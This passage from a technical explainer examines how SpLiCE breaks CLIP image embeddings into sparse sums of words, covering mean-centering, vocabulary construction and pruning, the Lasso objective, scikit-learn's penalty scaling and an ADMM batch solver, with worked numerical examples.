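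In their text, Bhalla and colleagues describe the inner rescaling in the last expression, but their formula for the reconstructed embedding omits it. The omission matters because the ℓ1 penalty shrinks the weights, which makes Cw too short. If $\mu_I$ has length 0.55, a typical remainder has length √0.7, or about 0.84. Suppose the words recover the direction of this remainder perfectly, but Cw has length only 0.3 (an invented figure). Adding the mean without the inner rescaling then gives a vector that is mostly the mean, with a cosine of 0.88 to the original embedding. With the inner rescaling, the cosine is 0.997.

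The same arithmetic gives a baseline for the reconstruction cosine. With no words, the reconstruction is just the image mean, which already has a cosine of 0.55 with a typical image. A reconstruction cosine of 0.6 would therefore be poor if measured after adding the mean back. The same value would indicate a much better reconstruction on centered embeddings, where an average pair of images has a cosine of zero.

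After centering, the average cosine in MSCOCO is zero both within each modality and across the two. Bhalla and colleagues take this as a sign that the modalities are now aligned, but centering would bring these averages close to zero for almost any two sets of vectors. When a set has a mean of zero, the average dot product over all its pairs is the squared length of that mean, which is zero. Across two centered sets, the average is the dot product of their means, which is also zero. Rescaling the centered vectors changes this only slightly. The averages therefore confirm that the shared components are gone, but not that a picture of a horse now lies near "horse".

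Bhalla and colleagues also decomposed the image mean to see what the subtraction removes. They got "closeup", "flickr" and "posed" without centering the words, and "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post" after centering them. They conclude that the mean encodes that something is an image and little other meaning. Most of the words fit that reading, but "flickr" is also the website MSCOCO's photographs come from, and "posed" suggests people in front of a camera. The mean therefore describes a typical photograph from one website, which is not quite the same as an image in general. The paper also reports no reconstruction cosine for this decomposition, so the words may account for only a small part of the mean.

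### How centering changes which words fit

Centering does more than move two clouds of points together. Leaving the rescaling aside, the score of word i for an image becomes

$$(z_0 - \mu_I)\cdot(t_i - \mu_V) = z_0 \cdot t_i - \mu_I \cdot t_i - z_0 \cdot \mu_V + \mu_I \cdot \mu_V.$$

For a given image, the last two terms are the same for every word. The second term, $\mu_I \cdot t_i$, is the word's average similarity to the MSCOCO images, so centering lowers each word's score by that amount. Suppose "pics" has a similarity of 0.21 with a photograph of a horse and 0.20 with pictures in general, while "horse" has 0.20 and 0.05 (invented numbers). Before centering, "pics" ranks first. Afterwards, "pics" has 0.01 and "horse" has 0.15. This ranking is better for a description, and the list now describes how the image differs from the average one.

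The same term appears in zero-shot classification. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) measured how reducing the offset affects accuracy on ten image datasets. They used a correction from Liang and colleagues that shifts image embeddings by −αg and text embeddings by +αg, then rescales them. At α = 0.5 the two means meet halfway, which should remove the offset apart from the effects of rescaling. Accuracy was on average 15.1 percentage points lower than with no correction.

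The reason lies in the point where the means meet. Before rescaling, the part of a class's score that the shift adds is $-\alpha\, g \cdot t_c$, plus terms that are equal for all classes. At α = 0.5 this is

$$-\tfrac12\,\mu_I \cdot t_c + \tfrac12\,\mu_T \cdot t_c.$$

The second half raises the scores of class sentences that resemble the average class sentence. Sato and colleagues found that classes with a larger value of $-g \cdot t_c$ were predicted more often, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 across the datasets. At the least accurate setting for each dataset, an average of 67% of the predictions that had changed from right to wrong went to five classes.

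Subtracting each mean separately, as SpLiCE does, avoids the bonus. When Sato and colleagues tried this with sentence templates suited to each dataset, such as "a satellite photo of a {class name}", the change in accuracy ranged from −4.2 points on Flowers102 (flower photographs) to +4.1 points on EuroSAT (satellite images). With the generic template "a photo of a {class name}", accuracy on EuroSAT rose by 15.3 points, possibly because some of the generic sentences happen to lie closer to satellite images in general and centering removes that advantage. Sato and colleagues regard centering as a way to diagnose the problem and do not recommend it as a general improvement, since its effect depends on the dataset.

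These figures do not directly predict SpLiCE's accuracy. SpLiCE adds the image mean back before classifying, so it compares the reconstructed embedding with ordinary class sentences, and each class keeps any advantage it had in CLIP. But SpLiCE chooses its words in the centered space, so centering could still affect which words it picks. On Flowers102, centering lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, so it changed the best-matching text for at least 4.2% of the pictures, more often for the worse. Sato and colleagues tested only class labels, and the effect on a vocabulary of 15,000 words could be smaller or larger.

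### Choosing the mean

Bhalla and colleagues use the MSCOCO image mean for all their datasets, including the tiny pictures of CIFAR100 and the portraits of CelebA. If a collection has its own mean $\mu_D$, subtracting the MSCOCO mean gives

$$z_0 - \mu_I = (z_0 - \mu_D) + (\mu_D - \mu_I).$$

The second bracket is the same for every image in the collection. For satellite images it would probably resemble words such as "aerial", which would then appear in many of the lists. Such words describe the pictures correctly and help show what the collection contains, but they take up space when the reader wants to know how the pictures differ. Subtracting $\mu_D$ instead would remove this shared part.

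A problem arises when no word describes the difference between the means well. If the difference is mainly blur or low resolution, the solver may approximate it with the closest words, and the same irrelevant words could appear in many lists. Using the collection's own mean would avoid this, but it requires enough images for a stable average and makes the word lists of two collections harder to compare.

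The vocabulary mean also depends on which words are included. Adding a thousand bird names would move $\mu_V$ towards birds and change the centered vector of every word, even those unrelated to birds. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) also subtract the mean of a large, varied set of words, but to find images that show a given concept. They center only the text vectors, then make the vectors of different concepts perpendicular to one another. They warn that, depending on the model, these steps may be unnecessary or even add noise.

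### What rescaling loses

Subtracting the mean loses no information, since one can add it back. Rescaling the remainder to unit length afterwards loses the image's distance from the mean. By the estimate above, the remainder of a typical image has a length of 0.84, so rescaling multiplies it by 1.2. An image closer to the mean, with a cosine of 0.8 to it, has a remainder of length 0.65, which rescaling multiplies by 1.5. This enlarges everything in the remainder by the same factor, including traces of the camera.

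Rescaling hardly matters for a single image, because all its word weights grow by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. It also barely changes the reconstructed embedding, with a cosine of 0.997 for a typical image. Comparisons between images need more care, because two photographs may contain the same amount of "horse" in CLIP's original space, yet the otherwise more ordinary one gets the higher weight. Averaging the weights over a dataset therefore gives ordinary photographs somewhat more influence than they would have without rescaling. Storing the length of the remainder as one extra number per image would preserve the information that rescaling removes.

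### Differences that a shift cannot remove

Two sets of embeddings can have the same mean but different shapes. Suppose the content of a picture is (0.3, 0.3), but the image encoder doubles the first coordinate and the text encoder doubles the second. The centered embeddings are then (0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6) before rescaling. Their cosine is 0.8, and adding the same vector to every image embedding can't fix this for every picture. In CLIP, for example, image and text embeddings are mismatched in which adjective goes with which object, and a learned linear map reduced this mismatch.

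After centering, the usual measures of the offset do not detect differences in shape between the sets of image and text embeddings. The distance between the means is zero whatever the shapes. A linear classifier also cannot separate the two sets perfectly, because if every image scored above some threshold and every text below it, the image mean would also score above it and the text mean below it, so the means would differ.

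Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, therefore used another test. They measured the distance from each image and each caption to its tenth-nearest image. If the two sets mixed, these distances would be similar for captions and images. The distances remained clearly different after a shift that gave both sets the same mean.

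They compared the shift with a method that removes whole directions. That method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and how to find their weights. They trained one for each of six CLIP-type models, on a million embeddings from LAION, a collection of captioned web images. Each embedding became a sum of about 20 directions, and an extra term in the loss encouraged similar weights for an image and its caption. They then sorted the directions by whether they were active for images, texts or both. A few strong directions were active for only one modality and behaved like constant offsets, which centering can remove. Other one-sided directions varied from item to item. For example, some responded to badly cropped pictures and others to patterns of names in text.

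Deleting all the one-sided directions made the distances for images and captions almost match. According to Dhimoïla and colleagues, search and zero-shot classification worked about as well as before. Their figures support this for five of the six models, where their measure of search performance fell by 0.021 or less. For the smaller of the two original CLIP models, it fell by 0.125. They took these measurements on embeddings reconstructed by the autoencoder, which lack 12% to 26% of the original variance, so some of what CLIP encodes was missing before they deleted anything.

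The shift in this comparison moved both means to their midpoint, and Dhimoïla and colleagues found that it harmed performance. Sato and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of midpoint may have caused this, so the finding need not apply to SpLiCE's centering. The difference in shape, however, probably remains after SpLiCE's centering. Before rescaling, the two shifts differ only by a constant that is the same for images and texts, so they leave the same distances between image and text embeddings. SpLiCE's image embeddings therefore probably still contain components that vary from picture to picture and have no counterpart in any word.

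One could delete the image-only directions before looking for words, but this would require training an autoencoder first, whereas centering only requires computing two averages. Later work on word decompositions also does more than shift the embeddings. GRACE learns a rotation, and canonical correlation analysis finds pairs of directions along which matching images and texts vary together.

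## Choosing the vocabulary

After centering, nonnegative sums of word embeddings can in principle reproduce any image embedding, so the choice of vocabulary mainly affects how many words a good sum needs and which words a reader sees. For example, the solver has to describe a rickshaw in other terms if the vocabulary has no word for one, and it can fill the list with kitchen words if the vocabulary has fifty of them.

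### How SpLiCE builds its vocabulary

Bhalla and colleagues wanted a vocabulary that covers everything CLIP could have learned and isn't tailored to any dataset. They took it from the captions of LAION-400m, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs from the web:

1. Count the single words and two-word phrases in the captions, leaving out samples marked as unsafe ("NSFW").
2. Remove entries until no two embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.9.
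3. Remove every phrase whose embedding has a cosine above 0.9 with the average of its two words.
4. Keep the 10,000 most frequent single words and the 5,000 most frequent phrases.

Word frequency serves as a proxy for what CLIP has learned, because a word that occurs in many captions gave the encoders many chances to connect it with pictures. This works only to the extent that the captions resemble the ones CLIP was trained on. Many open versions of CLIP were trained on LAION data, whereas OpenAI trained the original on its own collection. Choosing words by frequency also keeps the preferences of experts and language models out of the vocabulary. Bhalla and colleagues see this as an advantage because the word lists can then reveal CLIP's own biases and mistakes. But it also lets in web jargon such as "blackandwhite bw" and "last post".

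The limit of 0.9 on similarity removes near-duplicates. If two words have almost the same embedding, either one fits an image about equally well, and the solver's choice between them means little. The limit is looser than it looks, however, because the embeddings of single words share a large common component. Let m be the squared length of the vocabulary mean, and suppose that every word has a dot product of about m with that mean. Two words with a cosine of c before centering then have a cosine of

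$$\frac{c - m}{1 - m}$$

afterwards. The average cosines of antonyms before and after centering, 0.72 and 0.14, give m ≈ 0.67, and those of words and their negations give 0.65. With m at 0.66, a cosine of 0.9 becomes about 0.7. Bhalla and colleagues describe the pruning before the centering, so they probably applied the limit to the original embeddings. In that case, words with cosines of up to about 0.7 can remain side by side in the space where the solver works.

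The same step may delete words that SpLiCE needs, since without negative weights it requires both "day" and "night". Before centering, the cosines of the antonym pairs had a standard deviation of 0.11, which puts the 0.9 limit about 1.6 standard deviations above their mean. If the cosines are roughly normally distributed, about one antonym pair in twenty exceeds the limit and loses a word. The solver would then have to describe pictures of what that word means with other words, possibly including its antonym.

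Removing phrases that resemble the average of their words is meant to keep only those that add something their words don't. If CLIP places "red car" halfway between "red" and "car", the solver can build it from those two words, but it couldn't build "hot dog" from "hot" and "dog". Removing phrases like "red car" probably loses little, since they do little in CLIP to tie an attribute to its object. Some remain anyway, such as "black dog", which is among the main concepts for ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers, along with "retriever dog" and "poodle".

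The final cut removes rare words, and phrases of three or more words are excluded from the start. Bhalla and colleagues say that future work might change the two-word limit.

### Other sources and sizes

To test how much the source matters, Bhalla and colleagues built a second vocabulary from MSCOCO captions in the same way. They compared the two sources on CIFAR100, using either the 5,000 or the 10,000 most common words from each. With 10,000 words, the two sources gave almost the same zero-shot accuracy and reconstruction cosine. With 5,000, the cosine stayed the same but accuracy fell. The categories in CIFAR100 are mostly everyday things, which MSCOCO captions cover well, so the two vocabularies could still give different results on more unusual pictures.

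The unchanged reconstruction cosine is weak evidence of a vocabulary's quality. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced the words with 15,000 random vectors, the cosine was often about as good, but zero-shot accuracy was much worse. They also learned dictionaries directly from MSCOCO embeddings, one from the images and one from the captions. Both did worse than the LAION words at zero-shot classification. The dictionary learned from images did slightly better at finding the picture that belongs to a text, but only when the sums had more than 30 terms.

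Vocabularies written by language models have a mixed record. When Bhalla and colleagues substituted one from earlier work on interpretable classifiers, both accuracy and reconstruction cosine on CIFAR100 fell considerably. But the earlier researchers had asked language models for concepts that would help with particular classification tasks. Such a vocabulary is probably much shorter than 15,000 entries, and it omits concepts that don't help distinguish the classes.

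Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) got a better result with a broader request. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* presents their method, GRACE, which learns from many images or videos how to assign the word weights. For videos of human activities, they asked GPT-5.4 for an exhaustive list of concepts that might appear, and compared it with two vocabularies taken from human captions of such videos. The larger vocabulary contains the most frequent quarter of the verbs and nouns. The smaller one groups related words, so that "brush", "dust", "mop", "sanitize" and "scrub" all become "clean".

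| Vocabulary | Entries | Right clip chosen from five | Correlation with human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent verbs and nouns | 2,139 | 82.1% | 56.3 |
| Grouped verbs and nouns | 700 | 81.4% | 51.0 |
| Written by GPT-5.4 | 414 | 80.3% | 52.3 |

The third column comes from EgoMCQ, a test in which the program must find the clip that matches a text. The figures are for sets of five clips from different videos, so guessing would give 20%. The last column comes from ConVisBench, for which people rated how similar two videos are in aspects such as location and main action. Peirone and colleagues compared the two videos' word weights and computed the rank correlation between the results and the ratings, here multiplied by 100.

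The choice of vocabulary hardly affects clip retrieval, but it clearly affects agreement with human judgment. The language model's 414 entries did about as well as the 700 grouped words, since a difference of 1.3 points could easily be chance with only 610 pairs of videos. The 2,139 ungrouped words did better than both, perhaps because people notice the difference between mopping and brushing when they compare two videos.

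For photographs, Peirone and colleagues compared a LAION vocabulary of 15,000 entries with one of 18,490 entries from model-written captions of ImageNet pictures. On ImageNet and on Food101, a dataset of dishes, GRACE's accuracy differed by about one percentage point or less. On Flowers102, accuracy was 32.1% with the ImageNet vocabulary and 25.1% with LAION's, while prediction agreement was 41.8% with the ImageNet vocabulary and 31.9% with LAION's. When they also used captions in training, the difference in accuracy on Flowers102 almost disappeared, but prediction agreement still differed by more than four percentage points. They conclude that GRACE is robust to the choice of vocabulary, which seems right for ordinary objects and dishes but less so for flower species.

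A reference work can supply rarer words than web captions do. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) uses ConceptNet 5.5, a multilingual graph of general knowledge, to describe directions inside CLIP's image encoder. The method is meant to explain the encoder's weights, not individual pictures, so its scores don't show how well ConceptNet would work in SpLiCE. Some ConceptNet entries are very specific. After CLIP was fine-tuned on photographs of birds and pets, the descriptions of the changes included "red legged tinamous", "chiffchaff" and "egyptian mau". ConceptNet also has entries that few people would want in a description, such as "red and white factors".

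### Should the vocabulary contain the class names?

ImageNet has many classes for animal species and breeds, such as "red-breasted merganser" and "American Staffordshire terrier". Bhalla and colleagues point out that one or two words can't easily describe these animals. When they added the ImageNet class names to the vocabulary, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose significantly.

The gain arises because each word adds its weight times its cosine with a class sentence to that class's score, so one precise word can decide the prediction when the other words fit two classes equally well. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a picture of an American Staffordshire terrier becomes 0.2 times "terrier" plus 0.1 times "dog", and each word is as similar to this breed's sentence as to a related breed's. The two breeds then tie. If the breed's full name is added to the vocabulary, the solver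 might give it a weight of 0.1. If the name has a cosine of 0.9 with its own class sentence and 0.7 with the other, the right breed leads by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.02.

Including the class names in the vocabulary makes the classification test partly circular. If the vocabulary consisted only of the 1,000 class names and each image were allowed one word, the solver would pick the class name closest to the image. This is zero-shot classification, apart from the effects of centering and the sentence template. Accuracy would be close to CLIP's own, but the description would only repeat the predicted label. Accuracy can therefore be high with class names in the vocabulary even if the other words in the list convey nothing.

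Adding the names can be well defended, however. The solver isn't given the correct label, so it can correctly pick "red-breasted merganser" over 999 other class names only if the embedding supports that choice. The names are also legitimate words that a birdwatcher would use. A frequency-based vocabulary already contains many common class names, such as "camel" and "woman" from CIFAR100, so leaving out only the rare names would put the species at a disadvantage just because few people write captions about them.

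Accuracy with the class names added to the vocabulary is a fair measure of how well a short sum can stand in for CLIP's embedding, but accuracy without them better measures how much a general vocabulary captures. Bhalla and colleagues report both for ImageNet. A stricter test would let the solver use the class names but delete them from the sum before classifying, which would show how much the remaining words contribute.

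Adding specific names may also make the lists less descriptive. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that nouns dominate SpLiCE's output because a noun can imply its attributes, as "lemon" implies "yellow" and "fruit". Similarly, "red-breasted merganser" could replace "duck" and "red", which would help readers who know the bird but make the list less informative for everyone else.

Class names also complicate comparisons between methods. Gordon, Levi and Gilboa (2026), in *SCoCCA*, compute directions that images and texts share, then use labelled images to match each direction to an ImageNet class. On 500 classes, their method's accuracy was 0.74, compared with 0.75 for CLIP and 0.48 for SpLiCE. But their concepts are the same classes used in the test, so if SpLiCE ran with its general vocabulary, part of the gap comes from the words rather than the method. Gordon and colleagues also tested deleting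 a concept by setting the weight for an image's own class to zero. The predicted probability of that class fell by 0.87 with their method and by 0.20 with SpLiCE, but a method with one concept per class has an advantage here over one that can spread the same content over several related words.

Gentile and colleagues handled this problem better. They compared their descriptions with those of TextSpan, an older method with its own list of phrases, and then reran TextSpan with ConceptNet as its vocabulary. TextSpan's explanations were still coarser, so the vocabulary alone didn't account for the difference.

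### Near-synonyms and pruning

Even after duplicates are removed, a vocabulary of 15,000 entries contains many words for the same things. Peirone and colleagues sorted the LAION vocabulary into 120 groups of similar embeddings, with a median size of about 110. One group of 83 entries includes "kitchen", "kitchen design", "small kitchen" and "kitchen pantry". Another group of 101 includes "staring", "gazing", "observing" and "admiring".

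Near-synonyms in the vocabulary make a single weight hard to interpret, because a low weight for "forest" doesn't mean there is little forest in the picture if "rainforest" has a high one. To remove land backgrounds from pictures of birds, Bhalla and colleagues had to delete "bamboo", "forest", "hiking" and "rainforest" along with every phrase containing "forest". Near-synonyms also affect which words a solver selects and how it divides the weight among them.

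One could shorten the vocabulary much further. Peirone and colleagues tried this with the 2,139 verbs and nouns for video. They first calculated how many perpendicular directions are needed to account for most of what the word vectors contain. If $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ are the singular values of the dictionary C, then $s_i^2$ measures how much of the words' total squared length lies along the i-th direction. They took the smallest k with

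$$\frac{s_1^2 + \dots + s_k^2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_m^2} \ge 0.9,$$

where m is the number of words, and got k = 343. They then picked 343 words one at a time, always choosing the word with the largest part that the words already chosen could not reproduce. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 left only 79 words.

Pruning the vocabulary to 343 words lowered the correlation with human judgment from 56.3 to 51.4, and pruning it to 79 lowered it to 42.1. Peirone and colleagues write that one can compress the vocabulary heavily without significant loss. Keeping 91% of the correlation with 16% of the words is a good tradeoff, but the loss of 4.9 points isn't trivial. It eliminates the word weights' advantage over the original embeddings, which scored 51.7 on the same benchmark when compared with the videos' captions.

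In return, the descriptions become more compact. With the full vocabulary, the 50 highest-weighted words had 73% of the total weight, and with 343 words they had 99%. Some of this increase is automatic, since a smaller vocabulary has fewer words to share the weight. With 79 words the figure was 100%, which means almost nothing because 50 words are most of that vocabulary.

The selection method may explain part of the loss. It favours words far from those already selected, but the most isolated member of a group isn't necessarily its clearest name. It also treats words as redundant if a combination of others can reproduce their embeddings, though people may still care about the distinction between two such words. The 700 grouped verbs and nouns scored about the same as the 343 pruned ones, although people had designed the groups. Both results suggest that seemingly dispensable words still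 contribute to the match with human judgment.

### Missing words and filtered words

When the vocabulary lacks a word, the solver can either leave that part of the embedding unexplained or use the nearest words available. Using the nearest words is more troublesome because they look like a finding. In Peirone and colleagues' results for ImageNet classes, the strongest concept for volcanoes is "volcano", but the list for rickshaws begins with "tokyo", "flower delivery", "bike" and "fast delivery", and the list for oscilloscopes begins with "ultrasound", "heartbeat", "synthesis" and "casio g".

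Peirone and colleagues interpret "tokyo" as a sign of a link between objects and places. It may be one, but a simpler explanation is that the vocabulary lacks "rickshaw" and "tokyo" is partly a substitute for it. They don't say whether the vocabulary included "rickshaw". An auditor can test this explanation by adding the word and running the decomposition again. If "tokyo" disappears, the first result reflected the choice of vocabulary more than the content of the photographs.

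Unsafe content is a harder case because Bhalla and colleagues deliberately filtered it out. They removed captions rather than individual words, so a term stays in the vocabulary if it is frequent enough in the remaining captions. "Bra" and "underwear" stayed in, for example. Terms that occur mainly in pornographic or violent captions were probably removed, though Bhalla and colleagues didn't test what the filter removed or how it changed the results.

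The filter does little harm when the task is describing holiday photographs, and it may prevent embarrassing mistakes. But it removes some of the words an auditor most needs when checking a dataset scraped from the web. In CIFAR100's "woman" class, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts. When Bhalla and colleagues looked at the pictures, they found that some of the women were partially undressed. The milder words gave a useful hint but understated the problem. In a large dataset with only a few explicit pictures, averaging over all the images could hide even this hint.

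Gentile and colleagues' attempt to make CLIP safer also depended on the vocabulary. They used word lists to find directions in the image encoder that respond to nudity or violence, then suppressed them. These directions would have been hard to recognize if the vocabulary had lacked words for such content. Suppressing them had little effect. Given an unsafe picture, the edited model placed the matching safe caption among its top ten results 40.4% of the time, up from 38.9%. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 62.3%.

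Adding words to SpLiCE requires no training, only embedding them, recomputing the vocabulary mean and solving again. GRACE's experiments used the same vocabulary in training and in use, so adding words there would probably require retraining. Even with SpLiCE, an auditor has to know which words to add, which is the kind of decision that a general vocabulary was meant to avoid. The reconstruction cosine is a poor indicator of missing words. If no word for explicit content appears in the lists for a dataset, the auditor should first check that the vocabulary contains such words.

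## Finding the word weights

After the vocabulary is chosen and the embeddings are centered, SpLiCE finds the weights by solving a Lasso problem for each image, while several related methods add words one at a time. The two approaches can give different word lists for the same image, mainly because many words in the vocabulary overlap.

### From counting words to the Lasso

Bhalla and colleagues start from the problem one would ideally solve. Among all nonnegative weights whose sum points in nearly the same direction as the centered image embedding z, find those that use the fewest words:

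$$\min_{w \ge 0} \|w\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad z \cdot \sigma(Cw) \ge 1 - \epsilon.$$

The tolerance ε sets how close the fit must be, so ε = 0.1 requires a cosine of at least 0.9. To make the problem tractable, they replace the count of words with the total weight and turn the constraint into a trade-off:

$$\max_{w \ge 0}\; z \cdot \sigma(Cw) - \lambda\|w\|_1.$$

For two vectors of length one, $\|a - b\|^2 = 2 - 2\,a\cdot b$. Maximizing the cosine between $\sigma(Cw)$ and $z$ minus $\lambda\|w\|_1$ is therefore the same as minimizing $\|\sigma(Cw) - z\|^2 + 2\lambda\|w\|_1$, which is where the factor 2 comes from. Bhalla and colleagues point out that this problem is not convex, so a solver can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. A worse defect is that halving every weight halves the penalty but leaves the direction of the sum, and therefore the cosine, unchanged.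 The halving can be repeated forever, so the penalty has no lasting effect and no best set of weights exists.

Removing the inner rescaling solves both problems and gives the objective that SpLiCE uses:

$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \|Cw - z\|^2 + 2\lambda\|w\|_1.$$

This problem is convex, and a sum close to zero now fits badly. But the objective measures distance, whereas the original problem was about the cosine. To see how the two are related, fix the proportions of the weights and vary only the length t of the sum. Let θ be the angle between the sum and z, and let $q = \|w\|_1 / \|Cw\|$ be the total weight needed per unit of length. The objective is then

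$$1 - 2t\cos\theta + t^2 + 2\lambda q t,$$

which is smallest at $t = \cos\theta - \lambda q$, where it equals $1 - (\cos\theta - \lambda q)^2$. (If $\cos\theta - \lambda q$ is negative, the best length is zero.) The Lasso therefore chooses the proportions that maximize

$$\cos\theta - \lambda\,\frac{\|w\|_1}{\|Cw\|}.$$

This is the penalized cosine again, but without the defect, because halving all the weights doesn't change the ratio.

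The penalty also shrinks the sum. Words have length one, so q is at least 1, and the formula for t then gives the sum a length at least λ less than cos θ. SpLiCE's final rescaling makes up for this.

The ratio q depends on how similar the words are as well as how many there are. Two equally weighted words have q = 1.41 if they are at right angles, but q = 1.03 if their cosine with each other is 0.9. At λ = 0.25, the first pair has to improve the cosine by 0.10 over a single word to be worthwhile, and the second pair by less than 0.01. The ℓ1 penalty therefore increases very little when a near-synonym is added, whereas a penalty on the number of words would increase by the same amount for every word.

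Differentiating the objective gives a test for which words enter the list. At the solution, every word with a positive weight satisfies $c_i \cdot (z - Cw) = \lambda$, and every unused word satisfies $c_i \cdot (z - Cw) \le \lambda$. Before any word enters, $Cw$ is zero, so the list stays empty unless some word's cosine with the image is above $\lambda$. Bhalla and colleagues use penalties of around 0.2 to 0.3 for most datasets, which gives lists of 5 to 20 words.

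### An example with three words

Let the vocabulary consist of "sand" = (1, 0), "beach" = (0.8, 0.6) and "sea" = (0, 1), and let the image be z = (0.6, 0.8). The image's cosines with these words are 0.6, 0.96 and 0.8. Suppose that only "beach" and "sea" have positive weights at λ = 0.2. The cosine between them is 0.6, so the condition for used words gives

$$w_{\text{beach}} + 0.6\,w_{\text{sea}} = 0.96 - 0.2, \qquad 0.6\,w_{\text{beach}} + w_{\text{sea}} = 0.8 - 0.2.$$

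The solution is a weight of 0.625 for "beach" and 0.225 for "sea". The weighted sum of their vectors is (0.5, 0.6), which leaves a remainder of (0.1, 0.2). The dot product of "sand" with this remainder is 0.1, which is less than λ, so leaving "sand" out was correct.

At λ = 0.6, only "beach" remains, with a weight of 0.96 − 0.6 = 0.36. "Sea" has a dot product of 0.584 with the remainder, just below the 0.6 needed to enter. It enters when λ falls below 0.56.

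| Method | sand | beach | sea | Cosine with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, λ = 0.2 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.225 | 0.999 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Least squares on "beach" and "sea" | 0 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 1 |

The last row shows the same two words without a penalty. The penalty of 0.2 lowers each weight by 0.125, which is 17% of the weight of "beach" but 36% of the weight of "sea". Rescaling the sum to length one turns the penalized weights into 0.80 and 0.29 but keeps their proportions the same, so "sea" still looks less important than it is. A least-squares fit on the selected words would remove this distortion and would take little computation for a list of twenty words.

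### What scikit-learn solves

For their experiments, Bhalla and colleagues used the Lasso solver in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, with the option that keeps weights from going negative. According to the documentation of scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.Lasso*, the solver uses coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time and holds the others fixed. For words of length one, the best new value is

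$$w_i \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; c_i \cdot \Big(z - \sum_{j \ne i} w_j c_j\Big) - \lambda\Big).$$

In the example with λ = 0.2, suppose the solver starts with all weights at zero and updates "sand", "beach" and "sea" in that order. The weights are 0.40, 0.44 and 0.34 after the first pass, 0.05, 0.52 and 0.29 after the second, and 0, 0.59 and 0.25 after the third. "Sand" gets a positive weight only because it is updated first, and it drops out once the other two words account for its share of the embedding.

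The penalty needs converting, because scikit-learn minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2n}\|z - Cw\|^2 + \alpha\|w\|_1,$$

where n is the number of samples. In an ordinary regression the samples might be patients or houses, but here they are the coordinates of the embedding, so n = 512. Multiplying by 2n gives SpLiCE's objective with λ = nα. One must therefore set α to λ/512, or about 0.0005 for λ = 0.25. Entering 0.25 as α would mean λ = 128, and since no cosine exceeds 1, every weight would be zero. The penalties of 0.2 to 0.3 in the paper thus can't be values of α. For a CLIP model with 768 coordinates, the same λ requires α = λ/768.

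By default, scikit-learn also fits an intercept, which here adds the same number to all 512 coordinates. This is equivalent to giving the vocabulary an extra vector (1, …, 1) that corresponds to no word, is not penalized and can have a negative weight. SpLiCE's objective has no such term, so one should turn the intercept off. The documentation advises this when the data are already centered, but there "centered" means that each vector's coordinates average to zero, which SpLiCE's centering does not ensure.

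### Solving many images at once

To decompose large datasets, Bhalla and colleagues also wrote a solver that handles a batch of images on a graphics processor. It uses ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, which splits a hard problem into two easy ones. ADMM keeps two copies of the weights. The first copy, w, fits the embedding and may contain any numbers, while the second, v, takes care of the penalty and the nonnegativity. A third vector, u, accumulates the differences between the copies and pushes them together. For a constant ρ > 0, each round minimizes

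$$\|Cw - z\|^2 + 2\lambda\sum_i v_i + \frac{\rho}{2}\|w - v + u\|^2, \qquad v \ge 0,$$

first over w and then over v, and afterwards updates u.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives $2C^\top(Cw - z) + \rho(w - v + u) = 0$. For v, each entry is a separate problem with one variable, and the solution is a soft threshold. The three updates are therefore

$$w \leftarrow (2C^\top C + \rho I)^{-1}\big(2C^\top z + \rho(v - u)\big),$$

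$$v_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; w_i + u_i - 2\lambda/\rho\big),$$

$$u \leftarrow u + w - v.$$

The formulas in Bhalla and colleagues' appendix differ in two places. They have 2Cw where the first update needs $2C^\top z$. This must be a misprint, because Cw has 512 entries and cannot be added to a vector with 15,000. They also give the threshold as λ/ρ instead of 2λ/ρ. TU Berlin's *ADMM for Sparse Problems* also uses λ/ρ, but its first update has $A^\top A + \rho I$ and $A^\top y$, without the factors of 2. That version is correct for an objective with ½ in front of the squared error. The appendix appears to combine the first update of one version with the threshold of the other.

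A vocabulary containing only "beach" shows the effect of the wrong threshold. With λ = 0.2 and ρ = 5, the correct updates give v = 0.19, 0.36 and 0.47 in the first three rounds and converge to the correct solution, 0.96 − λ = 0.76. With a threshold of λ/ρ, they converge to 0.86, the solution for λ = 0.1, so a program with this error would still produce a valid decomposition, but for half the stated penalty.

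Bhalla and colleagues compared ADMM with the ordinary Lasso solver on CIFAR100 and found that the two gave about the same zero-shot accuracy and reconstruction cosine. This is evidence that the program works, although a comparison at equal numbers of words would not show whether λ differed by a factor of two between the solvers.

ADMM suits batches because the matrix $2C^\top C + \rho I$ is the same for every image, so the program can invert it once and reuse the result. With 15,000 words the matrix has 225 million entries, which take up 0.9 gigabytes in single precision. As TU Berlin's page notes, the matrix-inversion lemma makes each round cheaper when a dictionary has far more columns than rows. Applied here, it gives

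$$(2C^\top C + \rho I)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\rho}\Big[I - C^\top\big(\tfrac{\rho}{2}I + CC^\top\big)^{-1}C\Big],$$

which requires inverting only a 512 × 512 matrix. Each round then needs about one fifteenth as many multiplications per image.

With ρ = 5 and batches of 1,024 images, Bhalla and colleagues needed fewer than 1,000 rounds. They stopped when the distance between w and v, and ρ times the latest change in v, were both below 0.0001 for every image in the batch. A batch therefore takes as long as its slowest image. It is better to read the word list from v, because unused words have a weight of exactly zero in v but may only be close to zero in w.

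### Adding one word at a time

Matching pursuit does without a penalty and lets the user set the number of words directly. Statisticians have long used a similar procedure called forward selection, which according to Mairal and colleagues seems to go back to Efroymson in 1960. The most common version for CLIP is orthogonal matching pursuit:

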